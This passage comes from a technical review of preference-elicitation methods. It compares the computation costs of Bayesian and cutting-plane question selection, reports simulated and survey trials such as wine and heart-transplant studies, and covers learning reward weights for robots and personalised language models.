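
The program updates once for the answer it receives. But to find the question with the highest expected value of information, it has to work out what it would recommend after every possible answer to every candidate question. A catalogue of 10,000 items contains

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pairs, and so about 100 million hypothetical answers. At a millisecond each, checking them would take 28 hours. For questions with four options, there are about 400 trillion possible sets.

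*Gradient-Based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) estimates that evaluating one question takes on the order of Nmk² operations, where N is the number of items, m the number of sampled weight vectors and k the number of options in the question. With 10,000 items, 100 samples and two options, evaluating one pair takes about 4 million operations. Evaluating every pair would take more than two days at a billion operations per second.

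With only 20 items, Guo and Sanner's program took 10.4 seconds to evaluate all 190 pairs, or about 55 milliseconds per pair. Considering only pairs that included the current best item reduced this to 1.0 second. The restriction made little difference to the results, because after the second question the full search always chose such a pair anyway. At the same speed per pair, the restricted search would still take about nine minutes for 10,000 items.

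Cutting-plane methods usually avoid this computation because they don't score every question. The polyhedral method finds the longest axis of the feasible set and then the favourite products of two imaginary customers, which takes two passes through a catalogue. This advantage comes from the rule for choosing questions, not from using a feasible set. A Bayesian program could use the longest axis of its posterior in the same way, and a feasible-set program that tests how much each question would reduce minimax regret has to score the same large number of pairs.

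### Searching without listing every pair

**Recommendation-set search** repeats the replacement step from Viappiani and Boutilier's proof. It starts with any pair of items, replaces each with what would be the best recommendation if the person picked that item, and repeats this until the pair stops changing. With 10,000 items, each round requires computing only 20,000 expected utilities. The search can stop at a pair that isn't the best overall, so Vendrov and colleagues run it from ten starting points.

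**Gradient methods** go further by temporarily ignoring which items exist. Vendrov and colleagues let the attributes of the options x_1, …, x_k vary continuously and, in their simplest version, maximise the average over sampled weight vectors w of

Σ P(person picks x_i | w) × w·x_i.

With logit answers this is a smooth function, so the program can repeatedly adjust the attributes in the direction that increases it. None of these adjustments requires a pass through the catalogue. At the end, the program has to replace the invented options with real items. It finds the best real recommendation after each possible answer and asks about those items, because choosing the real item nearest to each invented option could produce two items that differ only on an uninformative attribute.

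With a million books, 500 sampled weight vectors and five options per question, the simplest gradient method took 1.0 second per question and the greedy method took 17.6 seconds. But with 1,682 films and two options, the gradient method took 0.88 seconds and the greedy method took 0.01, so gradients are only worth using for large catalogues. Gradient methods can also produce a mediocre question. On the book data, the first question had a value of information of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods. Starting the search from the favourite books of randomly sampled users made the results competitive.

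**Mixed-integer programs** suit products made up of yes-or-no features. Sauré and Vielma's expected D-error depends on a question only through the mean and standard deviation of the utility difference, but the variance contains products of features, such as x_i x_j. The program replaces each product with a new yes-or-no variable X_ij and requires

X_ij ≤ x_i, X_ij ≤ x_j and X_ij ≥ x_i + x_j − 1,

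which together force X_ij to equal x_i x_j. It also approximates the D-error function with flat pieces on an 8 × 8 grid. A standard solver can then rule out large groups of questions at once. With 12 features there are 4,096 possible products and about 8.4 million pairs, and the solver took 0.19 to 0.29 seconds on average, with a cap of one second. The number of extra variables grows with the square of the number of features, so Sauré and Vielma expect very long feature lists to need better formulations.

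### When each option is the solution to a hard problem

Some options don't come in a list. A delivery company choosing a route cares about distance, time, fuel and how well the driver knows the roads. Even if the weights on these factors were known exactly, finding the best route would be a hard combinatorial problem.

Both approaches require a lot of computation. Minimax regret, which usually assumes error-free answers, requires a search over routes and feasible weights together. A Bayesian method has to search over routes while averaging over many sampled weight vectors. Bourdache and colleagues considered choosing a subset of 100 items with a limit on the items' total weight, which allows about 2⁹⁹ subsets. A direct formulation of their expected-regret rule would need a yes-or-no variable for every pair of subset and sampled weight vector.

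They avoid this by starting with a short list of rival subsets. The solver finds the subset with the smallest expected regret against that list, then searches all subsets for its strongest rival. If the rival is new, the solver adds it to the list and repeats both steps. If it is already on the list, the solver has found the exact optimum for the sampled weights. Grouping 100 sampled weight vectors into 20 clusters makes each problem smaller. The average wait between questions was about four seconds.

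Constructive preference elicitation learns weights from comparisons and then passes them to a solver, which constructs the best option. Choice Perceptron, an earlier method of this kind, also calls the solver twice for every question. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, measured its waiting time on a routing problem in which the driver gets a prize at each stop and a penalty for each one skipped. It took 52 seconds per question with 20 stops and reached the 300-second time limit with 100.

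Defresne and colleagues instead generate 10,000 random routes before the interview and choose every question from this pool. The routes may break some rules, such as the minimum prize to collect, as long as a person can still sensibly compare them. Generating the pool took under 20 minutes for the largest problem, and choosing each question took at most 0.05 seconds.

Their method keeps neither a feasible set nor a posterior. It fits 25 weight vectors to the answers by maximum likelihood under logit choice, each from a different random start, and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Each route gets the score

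(1 − 1/t) × mean utility + (1/t) × standard deviation,

where t is the number of the question, so early questions explore and later ones compare good routes. The program divides the pool of routes into five clusters, picks two at random and asks about the highest-scoring route in each. Without clusters, both routes would have belonged to the same cluster in 98% of the pairs it chose. Most of these pairs still drew a clear preference, but the final route lost 13.5% of the best possible utility, compared with 0.5% with clusters.

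The table compares the two methods over 100 questions with 20 simulated users. Regret is the gap in utility between the final option and the best one, as a share of the best one's utility. A user counts as satisfied if they are indifferent between those two options.

| Problem and method | Seconds per question | Regret | Questions to reach 10% regret | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer configuration, Choice Perceptron | 0.54 | 6.6% | 51 | 55% |
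| Computer configuration, pool | 0.004 | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |
| Route with 10 stops, Choice Perceptron | 0.24 | 2.7% | 66 | 75% |
| Route with 10 stops, pool | 0.001 | 0.5% | 20 | 100% |

The speed comes almost entirely from the pool. When Defresne and colleagues let Choice Perceptron use the pool on routes with 20 stops, it was also fast, but its regret was 2.9%, compared with 1.4% for their method. The lower regret therefore comes from the better choice of questions and the new way of fitting weights. The pool removes the wait between questions, but the user still has to wait at the end while the solver constructs the final route.

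A pool is less convenient when the options change during the interview. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, asked people to compare explanations of individual Sudoku steps, and generated each pair with a solver. With simulated users, the average wait was 36 seconds. Deciding beforehand which cell to explain reduced it to 12.5 seconds but slightly lowered quality. Average waits were shorter with 30 real participants, at 1.4 to 3.0 seconds, because the simulated users' random weights sometimes favoured complicated explanations that took a long time to find.

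### Are Bayesian methods still too slow?

The table collects reported average times for choosing a question. They come from different problems and computers, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Options | Time | Year and computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Sanner, all pairs | 20 items | 10.4 s | 2010, Intel Core 2 Quad |
| Guo and Sanner, pairs with the current best | 20 items | 1.0 s | 2010, Intel Core 2 Quad |
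| Sauré and Vielma, mixed-integer program | 4,096 products | 0.19–0.29 s | 2019, iMac from 2012 |
| Vendrov and colleagues, all pairs | 1,682 films | over a day | 2020, Intel Xeon E5-1650 |
| Vendrov and colleagues, gradients | 1 million books | 0.94 s for pairs | 2020, Intel Xeon E5-1650 |
| Bourdache and colleagues | about 2⁹⁹ subsets | about 4 s | 2020, Intel Core i7-4790 |
| Foschini and colleagues, cell chosen beforehand | Sudoku explanations | 12.5 s, simulated users | 2025, Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y |

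Defresne et al. and Foschini et al. both still say that Bayesian methods require a lot of computation, citing Guo and Sanner (2010) and Bourdache et al. respectively. For ordinary catalogues and lists of product features, that claim is out of date. Approximate Bayesian methods choose a question in about a second or less, even on computers that are now many years old. Cutting-plane methods probably still need less computation, but a person who takes several seconds to read a question won't notice the difference.

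The claim still holds for a program that samples the full posterior accurately and evaluates every pair. It is also partly right for combinatorial problems, but the solver is the main bottleneck there. Choice Perceptron timed out on routes with 100 stops even though it keeps no posterior.

A program can also avoid much of the wait by working while the person reads. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the program can prepare the next question for each in advance. This doubles the computation, but a four-second calculation for each answer could often finish before the person decides.

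## Trials with simulated and real respondents

A simulated respondent has known weights, so researchers can measure exactly how far an estimate is from the truth. But simulated respondents make only the kinds of mistakes that researchers program. In a survey, people make real mistakes, get bored and sometimes give up. Their true weights are unknown, so researchers can only check whether the estimates predict further answers. The test is closer to an ordinary purchase if respondents might receive what they choose, but it still measures how good the predictions are, not how accurate the weights are.

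Comparisons are also hard to interpret because every method combines a rule for choosing questions with a way of estimating weights from the answers. If one method beats another, either part could be responsible. Researchers can separate the two effects by collecting answers with one method's questions and estimating the weights with another method's estimator. When market researchers apply the same estimator to every method's answers, they usually choose hierarchical Bayes. It estimates the distribution of weights in the population together with each person's own weights, so each person's estimate also draws on other people's answers.

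### When adaptive questions beat fixed ones

Toubia and colleagues tested the 2004 polyhedral method on four simulated populations, with 1,000 people for each combination of methods. Each person answered 16 questions by logit choice, picking one of four products described by four features. The populations differed in how accurately people chose and in how much their weights varied from person to person. If two products differed in one feature, with one at its best level and the other at its worst, the average person would pick the better product 73% of the time in the low-accuracy populations and 99.8% in the high-accuracy ones.

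The researchers compared polyhedral questions with random ones and with two kinds of fixed questionnaire. An orthogonal questionnaire varies the features independently, and a customised one is tuned to the average respondent in a pretest. The table shows the root mean square error in the weights estimated by hierarchical Bayes, on a scale where the average weight has size 1.

| Population | Random | Orthogonal | Customised | Polyhedral |
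|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy, varied weights | 0.892 | 0.904 | **0.883** | 0.928 |
| Low accuracy, similar weights | 1.027 | **0.964** | 1.018 | 1.033 |
| High accuracy, varied weights | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | **0.570** |
| High accuracy, similar weights | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | **0.418** |

Polyhedral questions gave the lowest error in both accurate populations and the highest in both inaccurate ones, though some differences in the inaccurate populations were not statistically significant. This fits the earlier argument that after a wrong answer, later questions focus on the wrong part of the weight space.

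Among people who answered accurately and had similar weights, polyhedral questions reduced the error by 40% compared with the orthogonal questionnaire but by only 6% compared with random questions. Toubia and colleagues were surprised that random questions did so well. They explain that orthogonal questionnaires are optimal only if all the weights are zero, and that asking different people different questions gives hierarchical Bayes more information about the population. Polyhedral questions also differ from person to person, so random questions are probably the fairer benchmark for the value of adapting to earlier answers.

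In 2007, Toubia and colleagues ran a similar simulation with eight questions to test the mixture of polyhedra, which allows for a fixed error rate. They combined four populations with four estimators, giving 16 conditions. Allowing for response errors when choosing questions significantly reduced the estimation error in nine conditions. It raised the error slightly in four, by at most 0.012, and none of these increases was significant. Adding an informative prior significantly improved on the original method in 12 conditions.

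The gains were modest. Under hierarchical Bayes, the error model alone reduced estimation error by 1–3%, and the error model and prior together reduced it by 3–11%. Among respondents who answered accurately, most of the improvement came from the prior. The prior approximated the true distribution of weights, and the assumed error rate came from the true population average, so a researcher relying on a small pretest should expect smaller gains.

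The original polyhedral questions also did better than random ones in all four of the 2007 populations under hierarchical Bayes, probably in part because the low-accuracy respondents were less careless than in 2004. They would pass the single-feature test 88% of the time.

Knowing a population's average preferences can partly replace adapting questions to each respondent. The 2007 customised questionnaire used perfect knowledge of the average person. Where people had similar weights, it beat the original polyhedral questions under hierarchical Bayes. In the accurate population, its error was 0.404, compared with 0.441 for the polyhedral questions. In the corresponding 2004 population, the customised questionnaire relied on a simulated pretest and did much worse than polyhedral questions.

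### Separating the questions from the estimates

Toubia and colleagues also used the analytic centre to estimate the weights in their 2004 simulation. With that estimator, switching from random to polyhedral questions reduced the error by a third, from 0.812 to 0.542, among respondents who answered accurately and had varied weights. Under hierarchical Bayes, the same switch reduced the error by 4%. Polyhedral questions therefore help most when the estimator uses only one person's answers. Hierarchical Bayes also uses other people's answers, which can fill some of the gaps that random questions leave.

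With polyhedral questions, the analytic centre gave a lower error for that population than hierarchical Bayes did, 0.542 compared with 0.570. It did much worse than hierarchical Bayes when people had similar weights, because it did not use other people's answers. To test this explanation, Toubia and colleagues moved each analytic centre towards the population average by a calculated amount. The errors fell to 0.863, 0.871, 0.510 and 0.403 in the four populations, lower than for any other combination of questions and estimator. The calculation used the true population average, so these figures are optimistic, but they suggest that a feasible-set estimate loses accuracy mainly because it leaves out other people's answers.

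In the 2007 simulation, the choice of estimator mattered much more than the choice of questions. With the original polyhedral questions, replacing the analytic centre with hierarchical Bayes reduced error by 23–37%. Improved versions of the analytic centre narrowed the gap, but hierarchical Bayes remained significantly better in three of the four populations and tied in the fourth.

Sauré and Vielma's data show a similar split between the polyhedral and ellipsoidal methods. They simulated 100 people in each of four populations and asked each one 16 two-option questions about products with 12 yes-or-no features. They then re-estimated everyone's weights with the same Bayesian model, whichever method had chosen the questions. The next table gives the estimation error on the same scale as before.

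| Population | Polyhedral questions, own estimates | Polyhedral questions, Bayesian estimates | Ellipsoidal questions, Bayesian estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy, similar weights | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Low accuracy, varied weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| High accuracy, similar weights | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| High accuracy, varied weights | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Errors fall from the first column to the second because of better estimation, and from the second to the third because of better questions. When people had similar weights, better estimation accounted for slightly more than half of the total improvement. When their weights varied, better questions accounted for over 90% of it. This makes sense, because a prior is much less informative about each person when people vary more.

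The ellipsoidal questions also did better on the two other main measures, both calculated from the common Bayesian estimates after 16 questions. In this table, the hit rate is the share of 100 new two-option choices that the estimated weights predicted correctly.

| Population | D-error, polyhedral | D-error, ellipsoidal | Hit rate, polyhedral | Hit rate, ellipsoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy, similar weights | 0.21 | 0.15 | 78% | 83% |
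| Low accuracy, varied weights | 0.61 | 0.41 | 76% | 82% |
| High accuracy, similar weights | 0.54 | 0.34 | 86% | 89% |
| High accuracy, varied weights | 1.36 | 0.96 | 84% | 87% |

D-error fell by 29–37%, but the ellipsoidal method is designed to minimise D-error. Predictions improved less, by 3 to 6 percentage points, and the improvement took time to appear. After four questions, both methods had a hit rate of 77% in the accurate, varied population.

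Answers to the questions chosen by the mixture of polyhedra were hardly more useful than answers to the original polyhedral questions. When the same Bayesian estimation was applied to both, their errors after 16 questions differed by at most 0.03 in every population. This agrees with the small gains from error modelling in the 2007 simulation. The ellipsoidal method's advantage in choosing questions therefore probably comes from more than allowing for mistaken answers. It also makes a trade-off between choice balance and the longest axis, whereas the mixture relies on a rule of thumb.

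Market-share errors show why questions and estimators need to be assessed separately. After four questions in the low-accuracy population with similar weights, the ellipsoidal method's own estimates missed the true market shares by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the polyhedral method. With the same Bayesian estimator for both, the errors were 16 points for the ellipsoidal questions and 19 for the polyhedral ones. The ellipsoidal method's larger error therefore came from its own estimator, probably because it pulls everyone towards the average person and so understates how much customers disagree.

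### Simulated people who fit the method

The simulated people in Sauré and Vielma's main experiment follow the model that the Bayesian ellipsoidal method assumes. Their weights come from the normal distribution that the method uses as its prior, and they answer by its logit rule. The other methods start from the same prior but don't assume logit answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the ellipsoidal method when its assumptions are right, but it provides no evidence about misclicks or a consistent bias.

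Sauré and Vielma also tested a mis-centred prior, in the low-accuracy population with varied weights. They moved the true population average away from the assumed one by as much as a typical person differs from the average. When each method used its own estimates, the ellipsoidal method still had the lowest error after 4, 8 and 16 questions. The results were more mixed with estimates from hierarchical Bayes, which can use all 100 people's answers to correct the assumed average.

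| Questions chosen by | Error after 4 | Error after 8 | Error after 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal method | 0.94 | 0.82 | **0.56** |
| Polyhedral method | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Mixture of polyhedra | **0.78** | **0.73** | 0.65 |

Both polyhedral methods produced more useful answers in the shorter interviews. This result comes from only one population of 100 people, but it qualifies Sauré and Vielma's conclusion that the ellipsoidal method kept its advantage. A researcher with a doubtful prior, a short questionnaire and a plan to pool everyone's answers might prefer polyhedral questions. The test also changed only the centre of the prior, so its spread, its normal shape and the logit response model were still correct.

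Simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues also favour the feasible-set approach. They tested several algorithms on the same 20 random weight vectors with six attributes, allowing up to 250 queries. With error-free answers, random questions never reached the target accuracy. Sieving needed over 100 queries as the target became stricter, while the analytic-centre method needed up to about 50. A hybrid of the two needed fewer queries than either of them or minimax regret, and about as many as attribute-wise binary search.

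They then added a random error of at most δ to each comparison, the kind of error that a margin on each cut is designed to handle. Attribute-wise binary search deteriorated the most, and the hybrid had 30% less error. At δ = 0.1, the hybrid's error was still below 0.35 for weights of length one. Guessing equal weights without asking any questions would give an average error of roughly 0.65 if all weights that sum to one are equally likely. The hybrid is more robust than binary search, but with errors this large its answers may remove only about half of the initial uncertainty.

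Zilberstein and colleagues didn't test a Bayesian method. Their results are useful for choosing between feasible-set algorithms, but they can't show whether a Bayesian method would have needed fewer queries or been less affected by noise.

In June 2026, Wei and colleagues compared their coordinate-wise method with the 2004 polyhedral method on a pricing problem for wireless headsets. The coordinate-wise method generally reduced uncertainty about the weights more steadily. The researchers assumed error-free answers, so this comparison also doesn't show which method would suit people who make mistakes.

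### What surveys can check

The 2004 polyhedral method had its first real trial in a survey about executive education. Toubia and colleagues questioned 354 potential students online for a business school that wanted to redesign its 12-month programmes. Each of the 12 questions offered four programmes described by eight features, including format, classmates' ages and tuition. Of the people who began the choice questions, 95% finished them. The school needed a single questionnaire, so the survey couldn't compare methods.

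The survey showed that the method could run on a live website, but the evidence that it worked well is weaker than it looks. The analytic-centre estimates matched every answer used to compute them, as the polyhedral method guarantees. Early estimates predicted later answers correctly about a quarter of the time, as expected if all four options are equally likely, and the researchers took this as confirmation of choice balance. People clicking at random would have produced both results, because the method can fit any sequence of answers and a random answer matches the prediction one time in four.

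The estimated size of the respondents' weights indicates how consistently they answered. The average was 1.5, between the 0.5 used in the low-accuracy simulations and the 3.0 used in the high-accuracy ones. A person with weights of that size would pass the single-feature test about 95% of the time. This suggests that the executives were accurate enough for polyhedral questions to be worthwhile, although the estimate assumes a logit model.

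The heart-transplant survey by Zilberstein and colleagues was much more demanding for participants. The 26 people who finished answered 39.8 queries on average (range 17 to 74), followed by ten validation questions. Another 22 people, 46% of those who started, quit after an average of 8.3 queries, and the researchers removed them from the study. The comparisons were hard to read and the interview was long, so it is unclear from these figures which of the two made people quit.

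The people who finished were also an unusual group, because the researchers recruited from academic communities and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. On average, these participants gave 37% of the weight to life years gained, 28% to survival on the waiting list and only 4% to the distance that hearts travel. However accurate each person's estimate is, a certificate can't correct for the missing views of people who quit or were never asked.

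The learned weights matched 75.8% of the validation answers, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". The margin of error on the 75.8%, estimated from the variation between participants, is about 7 percentage points either way. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so the weights captured some of the participants' preferences.

But the match rate is lower than the certificate would imply if its assumptions held. Suppose that someone's estimated weights are within 0.05 of the truth. Two non-negative options of length one are at most √2 apart, so the estimated difference in their utilities can be wrong by at most

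0.05 × √2 = 0.07.

A correct answer therefore can't contradict the estimate by more than 0.07. In the survey, 6.4% of clear preferences contradicted it by more than 0.1. For each of these answers, either the participant made a mistake at some point or their preferences weren't linear. The survey can't show which, because it has no true weights to compare with.

Zilberstein and colleagues tried to test linearity by having language models predict the same validation answers. A language model isn't restricted to a weighted sum, and it could also use participants' written explanations of their choices. For the 13 participants (half of the total) who had given at least one explanation, the linear weights matched 82.3% of the validation answers. In the table, the "close calls only" method uses the language model only when the linear weights imply a utility difference of 0.1 or less.

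| Language model | Past answers and explanations | With the linear weights as well | Close calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

No version beat the linear weights. However, the 13 people answered only ten validation questions each, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130. The result is reasonable evidence that these language models found no large non-linear pattern that the weights had missed, but it is not strong evidence that preferences are linear, and two of the three models were small. Participants who gave no explanations were harder to predict, perhaps because they were less engaged with the survey. Their linear weights matched about 69% of their validation answers.

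Finally, the researchers used the average weights to design an allocation policy and tested it on patient and donor records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years reached 92% without using the survey answers, so those answers contributed less to the improvement than the gap between 66% and 95% suggests. The optimised policy mainly improved fairness, raising the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 60.8% to 66.2%. The 95% figure can't be evidence that the elicited weights are right, because it uses those weights to calculate utility.

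### Choices with wine at stake

The 2007 study by Toubia and colleagues comes closest to testing the methods on real purchases. The researchers recruited 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, on behalf of a company that wanted to know whether Americans would accept screw caps on good wine. Each person answered two sets of choice questions, and a different method generated the first ten questions in each set. The wines differed in closure, type, origin, winery and price.

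Afterwards, each person ranked six cases of wine. Everyone except the Australians, who were excluded for legal reasons, had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case and was more likely to receive one they had ranked higher. The researchers measured success by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Because each person tried two methods, differences between people didn't distort the comparison of questions.

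Hierarchical Bayes was again the best estimator overall, with an average correlation of 0.411, compared with 0.350 for the original analytic centre. Allowing for errors raised the analytic centre's average to 0.366, but the improvement was not significant. Using population data instead raised it to 0.361, and this improvement was significant because it was more consistent across panels. In New Zealand, however, the analytic centre with population data did slightly better than hierarchical Bayes, at 0.434 compared with 0.421.

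The next table compares the questions, averaging over the four estimators.

| People | Adaptive questions | Correlation | Fixed questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | Polyhedral, no error model | 0.468 | Orthogonal | 0.430 |
| Australia and New Zealand | Polyhedral, with error model | 0.483 | Customised | 0.449 |
| United States | Polyhedral, with error model | 0.300 | Customised | 0.293 |

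Adaptive questions did better in each row, but the evidence is only moderately strong. Across all the panels that tried them, the advantage was significant at the 7% level for the original polyhedral questions and at the 6% level for the version with an error model, whereas the usual threshold is 5%. The second version's advantage was clearer outside the United States, where it was significant at the 2% level, but in one of the two American panels the customised questions did slightly better. The gains of 0.03 to 0.04 outside the United States are also smaller than the 0.06 gained by replacing the analytic centre with hierarchical Bayes.

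The trial did not establish whether modelling response errors leads to better questions for real people. The planned design never gave both polyhedral versions to the same person. Each version outperformed its corresponding fixed questionnaire by about the same amount, 0.038 without the error model and 0.034 with it. A programming error gave 204 Australians both polyhedral versions. The version with the error model predicted their rankings better, but the group was too small for the difference to be significant. The same error gave 227 Australians both fixed questionnaires, which did equally well.

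Small differences in correlation could still lead to different business decisions. In the American data, the customised questions implied that screw-cap wines discounted by $10 would win 44.3% of the premium market, while the polyhedral questions with an error model implied 39.8%. The researchers also used each set of estimates to design the most profitable range of ten screw-cap wines, and the two ranges shared only three wines. If the polyhedral estimates are correct, the range based on them would earn 19.4% more profit than the other. Nobody sold either range, so the trial can't show which estimates were closer to what customers would have bought.

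## Learning reward weights for robots and language models

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that earn a high score, called the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, someone has to set the weights. The system's users can rarely state them as numbers, but they can compare two behaviours, such as two drives by an autonomous car or two answers from a chatbot. Finding the weights from these comparisons is the same problem as estimating partworths.

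### Volume removal

Robotics researchers began using comparisons partly because few people can steer a robot arm with many joints well enough to show it what they want. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) adds that people also struggle to say how much numerical reward an action deserves. In a driving simulator that several studies share, the user watches two drives and picks the one they prefer. Four features describe each drive: the car's position in its lane, speed, heading and distance from another car.

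Sadigh and colleagues mix the two approaches. They keep a probability distribution over the weights, but they choose each question by how much volume the answer removes. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the steps:

1. Draw sample weight vectors from the current distribution (1,000 in their experiments).
2. Find the pair of drives A and B that maximises the smaller of E[1 − P(A | w)] and E[1 − P(B | w)]. These are the shares of the distribution that the two possible answers would remove.
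3. Show the pair to the user and update the distribution by Bayes' rule, assuming logit choice.

If answers were exact, the second step would be to look for a cut that halves the feasible set. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that this method approached the true reward faster than methods in which the questions weren't selected or no new drives were constructed for them.

### Why identical options looked like the best question

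In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that, under logit choice, a question with two identical options is optimal by the volume-removal criterion. Every weight vector gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer removes half of the distribution. No pair can guarantee more, because the shares removed by the two possible answers add up to one. But the answer halves the probability of every weight vector, so rescaling restores the original distribution. After ten such questions, the robot would have learned nothing, even though the volume removed would come to 99.9%.

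Nearly identical options have almost the same problem. The table compares three pairs of laptops, assuming logit choice with γ = 10 and a buyer whose w1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Quality and price scores | Volume removed | Information gained | Buyer picks the better laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) | 50% | 0.45 bits | 83% of the time |
| (0.62, 0.58) and (0.58, 0.62) | 50% | 0.01 bits | 55% of the time |
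| Identical | 50% | 0 bits | Neither is better |

If answers were exact, the first two pairs would be equally good questions, since the options in each pair tie at w1 = 0.5. The flaw comes from using a cutting-plane criterion with a response model in which close comparisons are unreliable. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that volume removal worked in practice only because the optimisation tends to stop at a local optimum, which is often a better question than the global optimum.

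Queries can be chosen by information gain instead of volume removed. Information gain ranks queries with identical options last. In simulations with 100 random weight vectors, it led to faster learning of the weights than volume removal on all four tasks. Adding an "about equal" button improved volume removal, but learning was still slower than with information gain.

The researchers also tested both criteria on people, 15 in two simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (significant at the 0.5% level), and they couldn't tell the options apart in several of the volume-removal questions. After the two simulations, people compared behaviours optimised for each method's learned weights and significantly preferred the one based on information gain. The groups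 were small, but the results agree with the theory.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer version of the 2019 paper, withdraws the earlier claim that choosing questions greedily by information gain is provably close to optimal. The proof needs adaptive submodularity, which information gain lacks. The longer version also concedes that the existing guarantee for volume removal is a poor guide to learning, because the guarantee counts volume before rescaling.

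The 2020 paper also shows that a single demonstration, even a clumsy one, can provide a useful prior. In simulations, ten comparisons after one demonstration achieved as much as 20 to 35 comparisons without a demonstration. On a robot-arm task where good demonstrations were hard to give, three demonstrations were less useful than one because they concentrated the prior in the wrong place. People who tried the method on a real robot complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. Bıyık and Sadigh had earlier shortened such waits by preparing ten questions at a time, but their method needed more questions.

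### Maximum regret

Two different weight vectors can lead a robot to take exactly the same path, and a question that distinguishes them is then wasted. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, make this objection to both volume removal and information gain. They measure the regret of a path as a ratio, the path's cost under some weights divided by the lowest possible cost under those weights. Each question then offers two paths, P and Q, which are the best paths for two weight vectors w_P and w_Q. The program chooses the pair that maximises

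regret of P under w_Q + regret of Q under w_P.

Whichever path the user rejects, the answer counts against a potentially expensive mistake.

Wilde and colleagues give two versions. One requires both weight vectors to be in the feasible set, as minimax regret does. The other multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of w_P and w_Q. They tested only the second version and compared it only with information gain, so they offer arguments against volume removal but no experimental comparison with it.

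The tests used simulated people and ten questions, and measured how much worse the learned path was than the best one. In the driving task with four features, the two methods did about equally well, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. With more features, regret did better. In an extended driving task, the median error was still about 5% after ten questions with information gain, but close to zero after eight with regret. In a task with 19 features, where a robot crosses a building with preferred and forbidden areas, regret found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions.

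Choosing questions by regret also made them easier to answer, because the two paths differ a lot in cost. In the four-feature task, the simulated people had a 94% chance of answering correctly, compared with 84% when questions were chosen by information gain. They answered by a logit rule while the regret method assumed a fixed accuracy of 85%, so a somewhat wrong response model did little harm. However, the measure of success favours a method designed to reduce path cost, and Wilde and colleagues left a trial with real people to future work.

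Their last experiment is relevant to whether to learn the weights or only a good decision. In the four-feature task, the path error in one traffic situation predicted the path error in other situations well (a correlation of 0.92), whereas the error in the weights predicted it poorly (0.28). Weights within about 11 degrees of the true direction gave the best path in every situation. Knowing the weights therefore helps in new situations only when the estimate is accurate, and ten questions are rarely enough for that. In the building task, neither error was predictive, because learning about the areas on one route reveals little about those on another.

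### A weight vector for each user of a language model

Developers usually adapt language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a single reward function on everyone's comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a problem with using a single function. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, always giving the first leaves 49% dissatisfied.

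They and another group independently proposed the same remedy. A neural network gives each response y to a prompt x several feature scores φ(x, y), which everyone shares, and each user h has a short weight vector:

reward for user h = w_h·φ(x, y).

Once the network is trained, only w_h has to be learned for a new user. If the user's answers follow a logit model, this is ordinary logistic regression.

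The other group, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also choose the questions. After each answer they compute the matrix

H = Σ s_i z_i z_iᵀ + βI,

where z_i is the difference in features between the two responses in question i, and s_i is the slope of the logit curve at the estimated utility difference. The slope is largest for close comparisons. The next question follows the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue, much as in the polyhedral method, although here the two options don't have to tie at the current estimate. A language model then generates two responses whose features differ in that direction.

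This method keeps one estimate and a confidence ellipsoid around it, rather than a feasible set or a full posterior. The estimate is still the peak of a Bayesian posterior, because the term βI comes from a penalty on large weights, which again acts as a normal prior. The ellipsoid has a proven coverage probability for every user, but its guaranteed size grows exponentially with the number of weights, so Shenfeld and colleagues use its shape to choose questions and don't rely on its size.

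On one dataset, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The next table compares the method with two baselines that also personalise a reward, after 5, 10 and 20 answers from simulated users. One baseline summarises the user's answers in a hidden vector that feeds into the reward model. The other represents the user as a point in a space and scores responses by their distance from that point.

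| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features, Shenfeld and colleagues | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Hidden vector (variational preference learning) | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Distance from a point (PAL) | 56% | 59% | 61% |

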